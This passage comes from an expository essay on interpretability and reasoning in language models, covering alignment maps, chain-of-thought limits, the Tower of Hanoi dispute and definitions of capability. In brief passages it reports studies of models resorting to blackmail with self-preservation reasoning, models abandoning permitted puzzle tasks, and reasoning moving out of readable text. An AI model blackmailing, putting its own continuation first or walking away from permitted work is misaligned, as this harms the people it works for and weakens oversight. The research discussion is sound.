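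The prediction depends on how she implements the algorithm. When she sees arrows, her own processing has to give the right value to the variable for "the second pair matches". A variable that exists only under a contrived map is unlikely to take the right value, because the map's builder fitted it to shapes and faces. Geiger and colleagues therefore expect a claim to be a good guide to new cases when its variables are native to the system. They expect the same of compact algorithms, because people and networks both tend to learn compact solutions. The maps we should allow may differ between brains and networks, and between tasks.

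### Whether a contrived match is a false claim

Other researchers would deny that a network with a contrived match implements the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call causal abstraction vacuous when nothing limits the map. *Parasite Features* requires a variable to be *faithful*, meaning that it accurately reflects the process that produces the network's outputs, and argues that matching under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Some philosophers would exclude contrived matches by requiring the variables to be natural, or to represent something on independent grounds.

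Much of this disagreement is about how to use the word "implement". Both sides can agree that a table of answers inside the map gives no information about the network's own method. The permissive definition lets researchers report a result without first agreeing on which maps are natural, but "this network implements that algorithm" then conveys almost nothing by itself.

But I think the disagreement is only partly verbal, since Geiger and colleagues seem too generous in the case of a single fixed behaviour.

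The adder that keeps a log of its digits looks up each answer under the log. It printed 87 for 48 + 39 because of the entries in its table, so "because it carried a 1" is a poor explanation, even if nobody ever gives the machine another sum. With a contrived map, we can predict the effect of changing the carry but not of changing the machine. For example, a misprint in the last entry used for 48 + 39 would spoil that sum but not 47 + 36, although the column method uses the same step for the tens in both.

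### Simple maps and native variables

The most common safeguard is to allow only simple maps, which have no room for a large table of answers. Simple maps also fit how networks work, because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums and can easily use information that lies along a direction.

Simple maps can produce false matches, as parasite features show, and can also miss real variables. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position as a size. In a simplified version with two symbols, *a* and *b*, each symbol has its own activation. The network adds 1 to the activation of the symbol in first place and 0.1 to the activation of the symbol in second place.

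| Sequence | Activation for *a* | Activation for *b* | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 1.1 | 0 | *a* |
| *ab* | 1 | 0.1 | *b* |
| *ba* | 0.1 | 1 | *a* |
| *bb* | 0 | 1.1 | *b* |

The two activations always add up to 1.1, and the second symbol alternates as the first activation falls, so no weighted sum of the activations can separate the sequences that end in *a* from those that end in *b*. A network can still recover the second symbol by subtracting 1 from the larger activation and then checking which of the two is larger. A researcher who tried only rotations would miss this variable. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear map, so for those models simple maps are a sensible place to start.

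Requiring native variables is closer to what we want, since the network has to process new inputs with the variables it already uses, but it isn't enough. In the example where a subject's gender seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural, both directions can be native to the model even though the connection between them is not. We therefore also have to check that the variable affects the output through the proposed connection in ordinary runs. There is no agreed test for this, and *Parasite Features* relies on a partly informal idea of two directions operating independently.

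### Parts the network can't do without

An interchange test shows that changing a variable is sufficient to change the answer. To test whether the variable is also necessary, we can remove it and see whether the network still works. Removing the supposed carry in Llama 3.1 8B hardly affected the model's sums, which is a good reason to doubt it.

However, a variable can be in use without being necessary. Suppose a column adder has two carry wires, and the second takes over if the first fails. The adder carries in the ordinary way, but cutting either wire alone doesn't change its answers. If both are cut, it gives 77 for 48 + 39 instead of 87. We would therefore have to remove parts in combination, and 20 parts have more than a million combinations.

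A part can also be necessary without being a variable of the algorithm. If a neuron outputs 1 for every input and later layers rely on that constant, removing it may make every answer wrong, although it holds no information about the numbers. An interchange test would reveal this, because swapping the neuron's value between two inputs changes nothing. It is therefore worth using both removal and interchange tests.

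### Short descriptions

A short explanation has less room for special cases added to fit the data. Its length should include the alignment map. The column method needs a table of only 200 entries, but the contrived map that makes any two-digit adder match that method needs almost 100 million.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They also adopt the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. On their definition, this means that no small edit would improve its score, where

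score = log(probability of the data if the explanation is true) − complexity.

If we measure both terms in bits, an exception that takes 20 bits to state is worth adding only if it makes the data more than 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable.

Choosing the shortest explanation can mislead when the data are only inputs and outputs. The estimating adder needs 541 table entries for two-digit sums, so the column method is a shorter explanation of its answers, but the adder does not use that method. A network that has memorised a random list of telephone numbers has no short explanation. Length is a reason to prefer one explanation over another only when both fit the network's internal states equally well.

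### Predicting when a model will be right

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether knowing a model's internal variables helps predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers tried to predict whether a language model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer correctly on five tasks. They then changed details that should not affect the answer, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign in a question about whether a price lies within a range.

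Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts with an algorithm that earlier researchers proposed and questions the model answers correctly. The researchers run the model on a new question, take the activations that hold one of the algorithm's variables, and insert them into runs on the old questions. If the model then produces the outputs the algorithm predicts, it has probably computed the variable correctly on the new question, so its answer to that question is probably right.

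The table compares this method with two others on four of the ten changed versions. One of the others uses the probability the model gives to its own answer, and the other uses a probe trained on the activations at the last token of the prompt. Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Where a method has several variants, the table gives the best score.

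| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Counterfactual simulation | Model's confidence | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price within a range, new currency sign | 96%, 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Who received the gift, names in another language | 98%, 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Factual recall, new examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 65%, 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

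Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten versions and on average scored 13.84% higher than earlier methods. It helped less when researchers knew less about the algorithm. On the unchanged exam questions it scored 0.785, while the model's confidence scored 0.810. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the exam's mixture of subjects, which have little in common except the multiple-choice format. The method of scoring outputs also matters, since a version that used only the first few tokens scored 0.624 on the new currency sign, no better than confidence.

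These results support the link Geiger and colleagues draw between explanation and prediction, and they support separating implementation from explanation. Variables with higher interchange-intervention accuracy were generally better predictors, but not once accuracy was close to 100%. Some variables in early layers had the right effects under intervention and still predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest using prediction to choose between locations that score equally well on interventions.

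All the experiment's variables came from rotations, so it did not compare native variables with contrived ones. A method can also predict well without revealing an algorithm. On unchanged price questions, the last-token probe scored 0.955, as high as any method, but its score fell to 0.627 when the currency sign changed. Success on new inputs is therefore most informative when they differ from the old ones in a way that makes the competing explanations predict different results.

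### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four criteria for explanations in mechanistic interpretability.

- *Model-level*: the explanation is about the network, not about the larger system that samples its tokens or gives it tools.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that really exist in the network. "The aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
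- *Causal-mechanistic*: it goes from cause to effect step by step without gaps. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" cites a law, whereas "its atoms vibrated more and moved further apart" describes a mechanism.
- *Falsifiable*: it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

Behavioural faithfulness requires only the right outputs, while explanatory faithfulness requires the explanation's intermediate states to match the network's activations at each layer.

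The ontic criterion is the hardest to apply. The claim that Llama 3.1 8B carries digits is about the model, describes a series of steps and makes testable predictions. It fails the ontic criterion if the model has no carry, because then one of its parts isn't real, but whether the model has a carry is what the researchers were trying to find out.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond to this kind of worry with an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in unobservable things such as electrons. It would be a miracle if a badly mistaken theory kept making correct new predictions. Likewise, if an explanation predicts a network's activations at every layer, and those activations have the right effects under intervention, the explanation is probably close to the truth. This argument is persuasive for the formula with five adjustable numbers that described modular addition, but much less so for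 a trained alignment map, because the map was trained to make such predictions succeed.

### Starting from behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers should begin with what a model does in varied circumstances. They are mainly concerned with claims that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions. Researchers have looked for beliefs by training probes on a model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. But a probe might be detecting what experts widely believe, because most true statements in the data are also widely believed.

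Even a genuine signal for truth might not be a belief. Philosophers distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, which means treating it as good enough to act on for present purposes. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, whereas what someone accepts can vary with the stakes. To tell them apart, we have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what changes. For a language model, Friedman and Duede suggest varying its training, standing instructions, prompt, available tools and how much of the conversation it retains.

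A 2017 neuroscience article by Krakauer and colleagues describes a parallel case. Some fish sense their surroundings with an electric field, and change its frequency when a neighbour's field interferes. Scientists studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey produces signals on a small part of the body. When they applied similar signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

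Friedman and Duede accept that work on internal mechanisms is worthwhile, but they don't expect it to provide the largest part of the answer to questions such as when we can trust a model. Their argument is strongest for states like belief, which we identify partly by a pattern of behaviour across situations. It is weaker for a process like carrying, which happens within a single run. No test on two-digit sums could tell the three adders apart. The fish do show that the choice of inputs can determine which mechanism researchers find. Huang and colleagues also had to establish which questions the model answered correctly before they could use its internal variables.

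### Stating a claim about an algorithm

A claim that a network implements an algorithm should therefore specify the algorithm, the inputs, the alignment map, how closely the network and the algorithm have to agree, and which rival hypotheses the researchers tested. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) show how much these details matter. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to judge whether "(P and Q) or R" is true, where P, Q and R are each a statement that two tokens are the same or a statement that they are different. Each statement was true half the time, and the model was right on 99.7% of new cases.

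Li and colleagues then tested whether one location in layer 7 already held the final answer. The interchange-intervention accuracy was about 78%, which is well above chance but hard to interpret. To find out where the match failed, they linked two inputs whenever copying the location's contents from either one to the other produced the output the algorithm predicted. They then searched for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs were linked. They found two, one consisting mainly of inputs where P and Q were both true and the other mainly of inputs where they were not.

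We would expect this if the location held R instead of the answer. When P and Q are not both true, the answer equals R, so swaps within that group work. When P and Q are both true, the answer is true whatever R is, so swaps within that group work too. Swaps between the groups work only when R is true on the source input, which is half the time. Two random inputs belong to the same group 62.5% of the time, so the expected accuracy is 62.5% + ½ × 37.5%, or about 81%, close to the observed score.

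| | A more precise claim about GPT-2's method |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | Find R separately, then combine it with whether P and Q are both true |
| Inputs | Statements of this form that the model judges correctly |
| Map | A rotation of the activations at one location in layer 7 |
| Tolerance | Swaps work for at least 98% of pairs within each group |
| Rival tested | The location holds the final answer, which fails for swaps between groups |

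How precise an explanation needs to be depends on what it is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They credit Dmitry Vaintrob with observing that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that we also have to say how we measure precision.

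Listing rival explanations matters because a single explanation can look convincing until somebody proposes another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* describes two studies, by Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024, that gave apparently valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model. Similarly, GPT-2 could be computing "(P or R) and (Q or R)", which is true in exactly the same cases as "(P and Q) or R". Li and colleagues found another location that matched "P and Q" almost perfectly, which favours the original formula, "(P and Q) or R". But a learned rotation can sometimes create such a match. A further test would be to remove the "P and Q" variable and see whether the model starts to make mistakes when R is false, the only cases in which the answer depends on whether P and Q are both true.

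## Algorithms run in one pass, in written reasoning and with tools

Researchers looked in GPT-2 and Llama for variables that would exist within a single forward pass. When a model writes out its working, the software runs the network once for each new token, and each run receives the text from the earlier ones. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and they call models trained to write a lot of it before answering *reasoning models*. The text can store intermediate results, so the passes together may carry out an algorithm that no single pass does.

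### Where the carry is

Suppose a model correctly answers 58,274 + 36,951 with 95,225. In the column method, the tens column (7 + 5) produces a carry, and removing that carry would lower the total by 100. Where the carry is, if there is one, depends on whether the model reaches the total at once, writes out each column first, or calls a calculator.

| Way of adding | Where a carry would be | Change that should give 95,125 | What runs the column method if it does |
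|---|---|---|---|
| In one pass | The activations | Replace the carry's activations with those from a sum without one | The network |
| Written columns | The text | Change the written "carry 1" to "carry 0" and let the model continue | The network together with its text |
| Calculator | The calculator's circuits, if it works in decimal | Switch off the carry in the calculator | The calculator |

A model that answers an addition problem without written working has to allow for carries before it writes anything, because the largest digit comes first. Looking for those carries inside the network raises all the earlier problems with alignment maps. A written carry is much easier to test because we can read it and change it. But the network still has to work out 7 + 5 within a pass, perhaps from a table or by combining rough rules. The column method may therefore describe the whole run without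 describing how the network computes each step.

With a calculator, the network doesn't need to carry digits. It writes the two numbers in a form that the surrounding software recognises, then copies the result into its answer. We can check whether it copies the result by changing 95,225 to 95,226 before the software returns it. If the network still answers 95,225, it either did the sum itself or detected the error and did the sum again.

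### What a single pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can do many steps in parallel but only a limited number in sequence, however long the input is. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a single pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than polynomially with the length of the input. Some gates may check whether most of their inputs are 1.

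Addition is in TC⁰. A column receives a carry if the digits in some column to its right total 10 or more and every column in between totals 9 or more, and a circuit can check this for all columns at once. So this limit doesn't stop a single pass from adding long numbers. But under standard conjectures about such classes, a single pass can't simulate every finite automaton on inputs of any length, or always tell whether a chain of one-way links connects one point in a graph to another. The shortcuts that Bingbin Liu and colleagues found are consistent with this, because in general they need more layers for longer inputs.

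Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how these limits change if the model writes some steps before it answers an input of length n.

| Written steps | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with working memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Every finite automaton, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

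The proof that written steps help uses a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the current symbol at a given place on the tape, the next pass looks back for the last token that records a write there. Conversely, a Turing machine can imitate t written steps on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² steps of its own, which limits how much the written steps can add.

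*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains the gain in terms of depth. Once the model has written an intermediate value, the next pass takes it as input and needs no layers to recompute it. With T written steps, a transformer can therefore evaluate a circuit of T gates, however many layers the circuit has. A row of dots would not help in this way because it contains no intermediate results.

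*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that slightly more steps always make more problems solvable, for any reasonable number of steps r that is at least n. A simple argument from Turing machines shows only that r^9 steps can solve more problems than r steps. The paper proves the sharper result by contradiction. If r^1.01 steps could solve no more problems than r steps, padding inputs with blank symbols would show that r^1.02 steps couldn't either, and repeating the argument would eventually contradict the result for r^9. Unlike the claims about what a single pass can't do, this proof doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

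All these results are about idealised transformers. For a transformer to imitate a Turing machine, Merrill and Sabharwal assume attention that averages equally over the tokens it selects, a small change to how layers rescale their inputs, and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the total length. Such details affect what a transformer can compute. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists a result that, with ordinary attention and fixed precision, about log n written steps are not enough even to tell whether a long string contains an even number of 1s. The proofs also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

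Some new models may not have a fixed depth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reposts a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra would use a technique called "recurrent depth". If this means running the same layers repeatedly before writing a token, the limits on a single pass would not apply in the same form, and the model would keep some intermediate results in its activations instead of writing them out.

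### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on the third peg. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution, but one short procedure works for any number of disks.

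*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on this and three other puzzles. The models had to list every move without tools, and a simulator checked the lists. For each puzzle size, the researchers analysed 25 attempts of up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help, and near the point of collapse the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles grew. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

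Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the test. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the limit. Another puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a three-person boat, yet models scored zero for not solving it. Lawsen also cited a model that stopped listing moves and wrote that the pattern continues. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials.

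Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Their main result still holds, because the models failed on much smaller puzzles, including a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs that takes only 11 crossings. Lawsen accepts that the models' accuracy on Hanoi collapses on puzzles well within the output limit, and suggests that the models choose to stop early. That could explain a wrong move at move 40 only if the model had already stopped working out the moves.

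*Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, by thezvi, offers some evidence that this happened. It quotes someone who repeated the test and found that, above about 7 disks, Claude Sonnet stated the algorithm and then listed moves without reasoning about each one. This would explain both the shorter reasoning and the early mistakes.

### Knowing a procedure, carrying it out and using it

A model can fail at Hanoi because it doesn't know a procedure, makes a slip while carrying one out, or doesn't use the one it knows. Lawsen's programs are good evidence that the models knew the procedure, but no evidence that a model could carry out all 32,767 moves for 15 disks, since a computer makes those moves when it runs the program.

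Rare errors are enough to make accuracy collapse suddenly as the number of moves grows. If a model gets each move right with probability p and its errors are independent, its chance of a perfect solution is p raised to the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions if 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
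| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically none | 2% |

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and still found sudden collapses. They took these as a sign of heuristics, because they expected a model that runs a real algorithm to get worse gradually. But the formula behind the table above, which also comes from their paper, predicts a collapse for a model that follows the right algorithm and occasionally makes a mistake. A collapse alone is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm a model runs.

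Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, shuffled the labels on 10 disks so that memorised solutions would not help, and gave the models a rule for choosing the disk so that they did not have to find a procedure. The rule was to write the number of the move in binary and find the rightmost 1. Move 12 is 1100, with its rightmost 1 in the third place from the right, so it moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still fell as more moves were required. A curve that assumed independent errors fitted the results poorly, but one derived from small errors that build up in the model's attention fitted well. This is good evidence that slips cause much of the collapse, though the second curve has two adjustable numbers, so its fit could also be consistent with other explanations.

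*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also tested execution alone by giving models everything else they needed. The models received a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then a list of words, and had to keep a running total of the matching numbers. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps. Its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

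Some failures do come from abandoning the task. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on Hanoi puzzles with 2 to 12 disks and used a panel of language models to sort the failures. In 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's, the model abandoned the task and wrote that it lacked the capacity to finish. The share was 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So Lawsen's explanation fits the two main models in Apple's study better than it fits some later ones, which mostly attempted the puzzle and made wrong moves.

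A model may also use different procedures for different cases. Raju and Netrapalli found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at plain addition varied erratically with the length of the numbers. When the prompt made it work digit by digit, its accuracy followed their curve. They suggest that without that prompt, the model switches between algorithms.

### Sharing the work with other programs

A system built around a model can carry out a procedure more reliably than the model alone. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to a model produces only one step, and the system chooses each step by a vote among several answers. Suppose each answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Over the whole puzzle, single answers would give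 about 1,000 mistakes on average, majority votes among three answers about 3, and majority votes among five about 0.01.

The software that passes the disks' positions from call to call and counts the votes helps implement the algorithm here. But dividing the task is not always enough. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a Spanish team repeated Apple's experiments and also had models solve Hanoi in stages. According to The Decoder, the models still failed with eight or more disks, and the study largely supports Apple's observations but disputes Apple's interpretation of them.

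A tool can also serve as memory. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes small models that could search an external store while they worked. Some of them, trained on puzzles with up to 8 disks, got at least 99.75% of tokens right on 12 disks, although the share of perfect solutions varied between training runs. We could test whether such a model uses a stored value by changing that value and checking whether the later moves change to match.

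Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to test reasoning, and compared a model that uses tools to a student who uses software in a calculus exam. Excluding tools makes sense if the claim is about what a network can do with only its own text. But it doesn't rule out that a network and a program can implement an algorithm together. Whether to credit the model with the result depends on whether we count the program as part of the model.

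### When the written steps do the work

An explanation written after an answer, like Claude's account of carrying the 1, can't have produced that answer. Reasoning written before an answer might not have produced it either, if the network's activations had already determined the answer.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests for this with 50 correct answers from each model on each dataset. One test replaces the reasoning with "...", and another inserts a mistake that implies the opposite answer. If the answer stays the same in both tests, the model didn't need the text for that question. But it may still have used the text in the ordinary run, as an adder with a spare carry wire uses the spare only if the main wire is cut.

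Written reasoning often has this kind of redundancy. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or removing a single step had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases. The paper attributes this to the model's ability to recover the answer from other steps. To test whether a sum depends on a written carry, we would therefore have to change every place where the carry or its result appears.

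The effect of editing a model's written reasoning also depends on where the new text comes from. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines test scenarios in which a model may resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing. Replacing a sentence of the reasoning with one written by hand or by another model had almost no effect on how often the model did either. When the model itself wrote a different sentence and continued from there, the rates fell by up to 100% for some kinds of sentence, though replacing sentences about self-preservation still had little effect. The models often ignored or quickly overwrote the artificial sentences. Like activations that no ordinary input produces, such sentences can give a misleading picture of how the model normally works.

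Showing that written steps matter is easier when the model fails without them. The difference between fewer than four steps and over 100 in the running-total experiment is strong evidence that R1's text does some of the computing, although R1 also had extra training. Sinha and colleagues found more direct evidence by planting errors in the record of a model's earlier totals. Models that answered without reasoning then made more mistakes on later steps, but reasoning models did not. The researchers counted a step as correct if it followed correctly from the previous total, so the additional mistakes were not just old errors carried forward.

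Some models replace written steps with vectors, lists of numbers that they feed back into the network without turning them into words. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that shifting these vectors towards an answer changed the final output in 21.5% of cases. Deleting vectors also changed answers, more often when the researchers kept fewer of the early ones. The vectors therefore affect the answer, but nobody can read a carry from them as they could from a written column. Finding one would again require an alignment map.

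## What it is for a model to have a capability

The Tower of Hanoi dispute was partly about what models can do, as distinct from what they do on a given occasion. Shojaee and colleagues took wrong lists of moves as evidence that the models lacked an ability, whereas Lawsen thought the models had stopped early. They could not settle this without some idea of what it is to have the ability. On some accounts, it depends only on how the model behaves in various circumstances, and on another it depends on the algorithm the model has learned.

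### Competence and performance

In 1965 Chomsky distinguished *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a child may know that other people can have false beliefs but fail a test of this because she misunderstands the question. Similarly, a model that has had only the first stage of training may not answer in the required format, yet still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. Grzankowski and colleagues think that an isolated failure rarely rules out a capability that other evidence supports. The task may have made extra demands, the model may have run out of computation, or one process in the network may have interfered with another.

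The distinction between competence and performance can also make it impossible to refute a claim that a model has a capability, since anyone can blame a failure on performance. To prevent this, we have to state the conditions under which the model would succeed, and then test it under those conditions.

### Reliable success under some conditions

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. To test him, we need vases, a way to mark his answers, and suitable conditions, such as good lighting. In a test of a language model's addition, the vases are replaced by pairs of numbers, which Harding and Sharadin call *queries*. The *background conditions* include the method of sampling tokens and the prompt that turns a query into an input.

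We also have to decide what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the network itself and treat everything around it as background, including the tokenizer, the sampling method and any content filters. On their view, if a filter blocks every harmful output, the model still has the harmful capability, although the model and filter together lack it. They regard this boundary as largely a convention. Anything that stays the same in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model, and an elaborate arrangement of several model calls may count as a new model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division to describe tests.

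Harding and Sharadin say they identify models by their weights and architecture, "in other words, by the function they compute". But these are different criteria. The three adders compute the same function, so they would be one model if we identified models by function, but three if we identified them by weights and architecture. To ask which algorithm a model has learned, we have to identify the model by its weights.

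The simplest account of capability is that a model can do a task if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the queries. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis and think most machine-learning researchers assume it. According to Jaster's *Agents' Abilities* (2020), the tradition it belongs to grew out of the logic and semantics of words like "can" and "must", where "can" expresses a restricted kind of possibility. The account explains why failing with a bad prompt doesn't count against a capability if a better prompt works.

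### Accidental success

The word "reliably" excludes lucky guesses. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and one token per answer, it has one chance in 10⁵⁰ of getting ten sums right in a row. Nobody would say such a run showed it could add. But Harding and Sharadin count the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, among the background conditions. Some long enough seed could make UNIFORM pass an entire test, so the orthodox account also has to require success across seeds.

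In another of their examples, someone tells a model to output 57 whatever it is asked, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct but is no evidence that it can add. Only 58 of the 10,000 two-digit sums equal 57, so the model would fail a full test with this prompt. But Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from queries to inputs. One such function computes each total in advance and returns an instruction to print it. The model would then answer every query correctly, and on the orthodox account it would wrongly count as able to add.

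Kevin could also do well because he had seen all the test vases before and remembered which were forgeries. Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of causes and effects, so its score on that dataset is weak evidence of how well it reasons about causes.

Kevin might identify the forged vases by their condition, which works if the forgeries happen to be the damaged ones. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that three simple rules explained much of BERT's success at predicting whether one sentence follows from another. One rule was to predict "yes" when the sentences shared enough words. This rule fails for "the doctor advised the lawyer" and "the lawyer advised the doctor", and BERT did worse on examples written to expose such failures.

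Harding and Sharadin think these cases also count against the orthodox account, but a defender can reasonably reply that Kevin is reliable only across the queries in the test, not across all of them, because his memory and his rule of thumb both fail on other vases. Harding and Sharadin accept in a footnote that he could detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase or if his rule worked for all of them. Memorised items and lucky heuristics are therefore mainly a problem for tests with too few kinds of query. The prompts that contain the answers are a more serious problem for the definition, because no further query would reveal the mistake.

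### What the model would do if it tried

A rival tradition in philosophy, which Jaster traces to Hume and to G. E. Moore's work of 1912, explains an ability by what someone would do if they chose to. Harding and Sharadin combine this idea with the orthodox account. On their analysis, a model M can do X if and only if there are background conditions under which the following holds reliably across the queries:

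*If the best explanation of M's output is that the output is directed at doing X, then M succeeds in doing X.*

For convenience, they say that a model "tries" to do X when it produces this kind of output, without implying that it has a will or intentions. A model can try in this sense and still get the answer wrong.

One proposed test for what an output is directed at involves changing the input. Under this test, an output is directed at X if it meets two conditions.

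- The output changes when we make a change to the input that matters for X, such as replacing 23 with 24.
- The output stays the same when we make a change that doesn't matter for X, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead of "23 + 34".

A model told to print 57 fails the first condition. One told to print a random number from 50 to 60 will usually fail the second, because it may print a different number when we reword the question.

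The test must change the numbers in ways that alter the correct answer. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 changes both numbers but not the total, so a perfect adder still outputs 57. A model can also meet both conditions without trying to add. For example, a model that multiplies whenever it is asked to add would answer 782 for 23 + 34, give another number when 23 becomes 24, and ignore rewording. Harding and Sharadin's definition correctly excludes this model, because multiplication explains its outputs better than addition does. They say that to rule out a rival explanation, we must find inputs for which it predicts a different output.

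Their procedure for evaluating a model is as follows.

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and run the model on every query under each set.
3. Using a test fixed in advance, discard the outputs that are not directed at the task.
4. Conclude that the model has the capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries that remain. If there is no such set, conclude that it lacks the capability.

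Researchers can try only some of the possible conditions, so a negative result is always less certain than a positive one. Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing two models under the best conditions for each, since a prompt that suits one may hamper the other. If researchers discard the outputs where a model wasn't trying, a model that tries on only 3 of 1,000 queries and gets all 3 right has a perfect record. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on such small numbers.

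They discuss an extreme case in which training has made a model refuse so completely that no prompt can get it to try a task. It might still be true that the model would succeed *if* it tried, although we would probably say that it had lost the ability. They suggest adding a requirement from the philosophy of action that the model have some action available to it which, if tried, would typically complete the task. For a language model, they would measure availability by the probability of the outputs that count as taking that action.

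Harding and Sharadin admit that their test has other limits. It depends on behaviour, so it can't distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour under all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, there may be no irrelevant change to make to the input, because any rewording changes what the model should produce. It can also be unclear how much we must reword a question before a memorised answer no longer fits it. Finally, behaviour never fully determines the best explanation of an output, and they accept that we may have to examine the model's internal states and intervene on them.

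### Capability as a disposition

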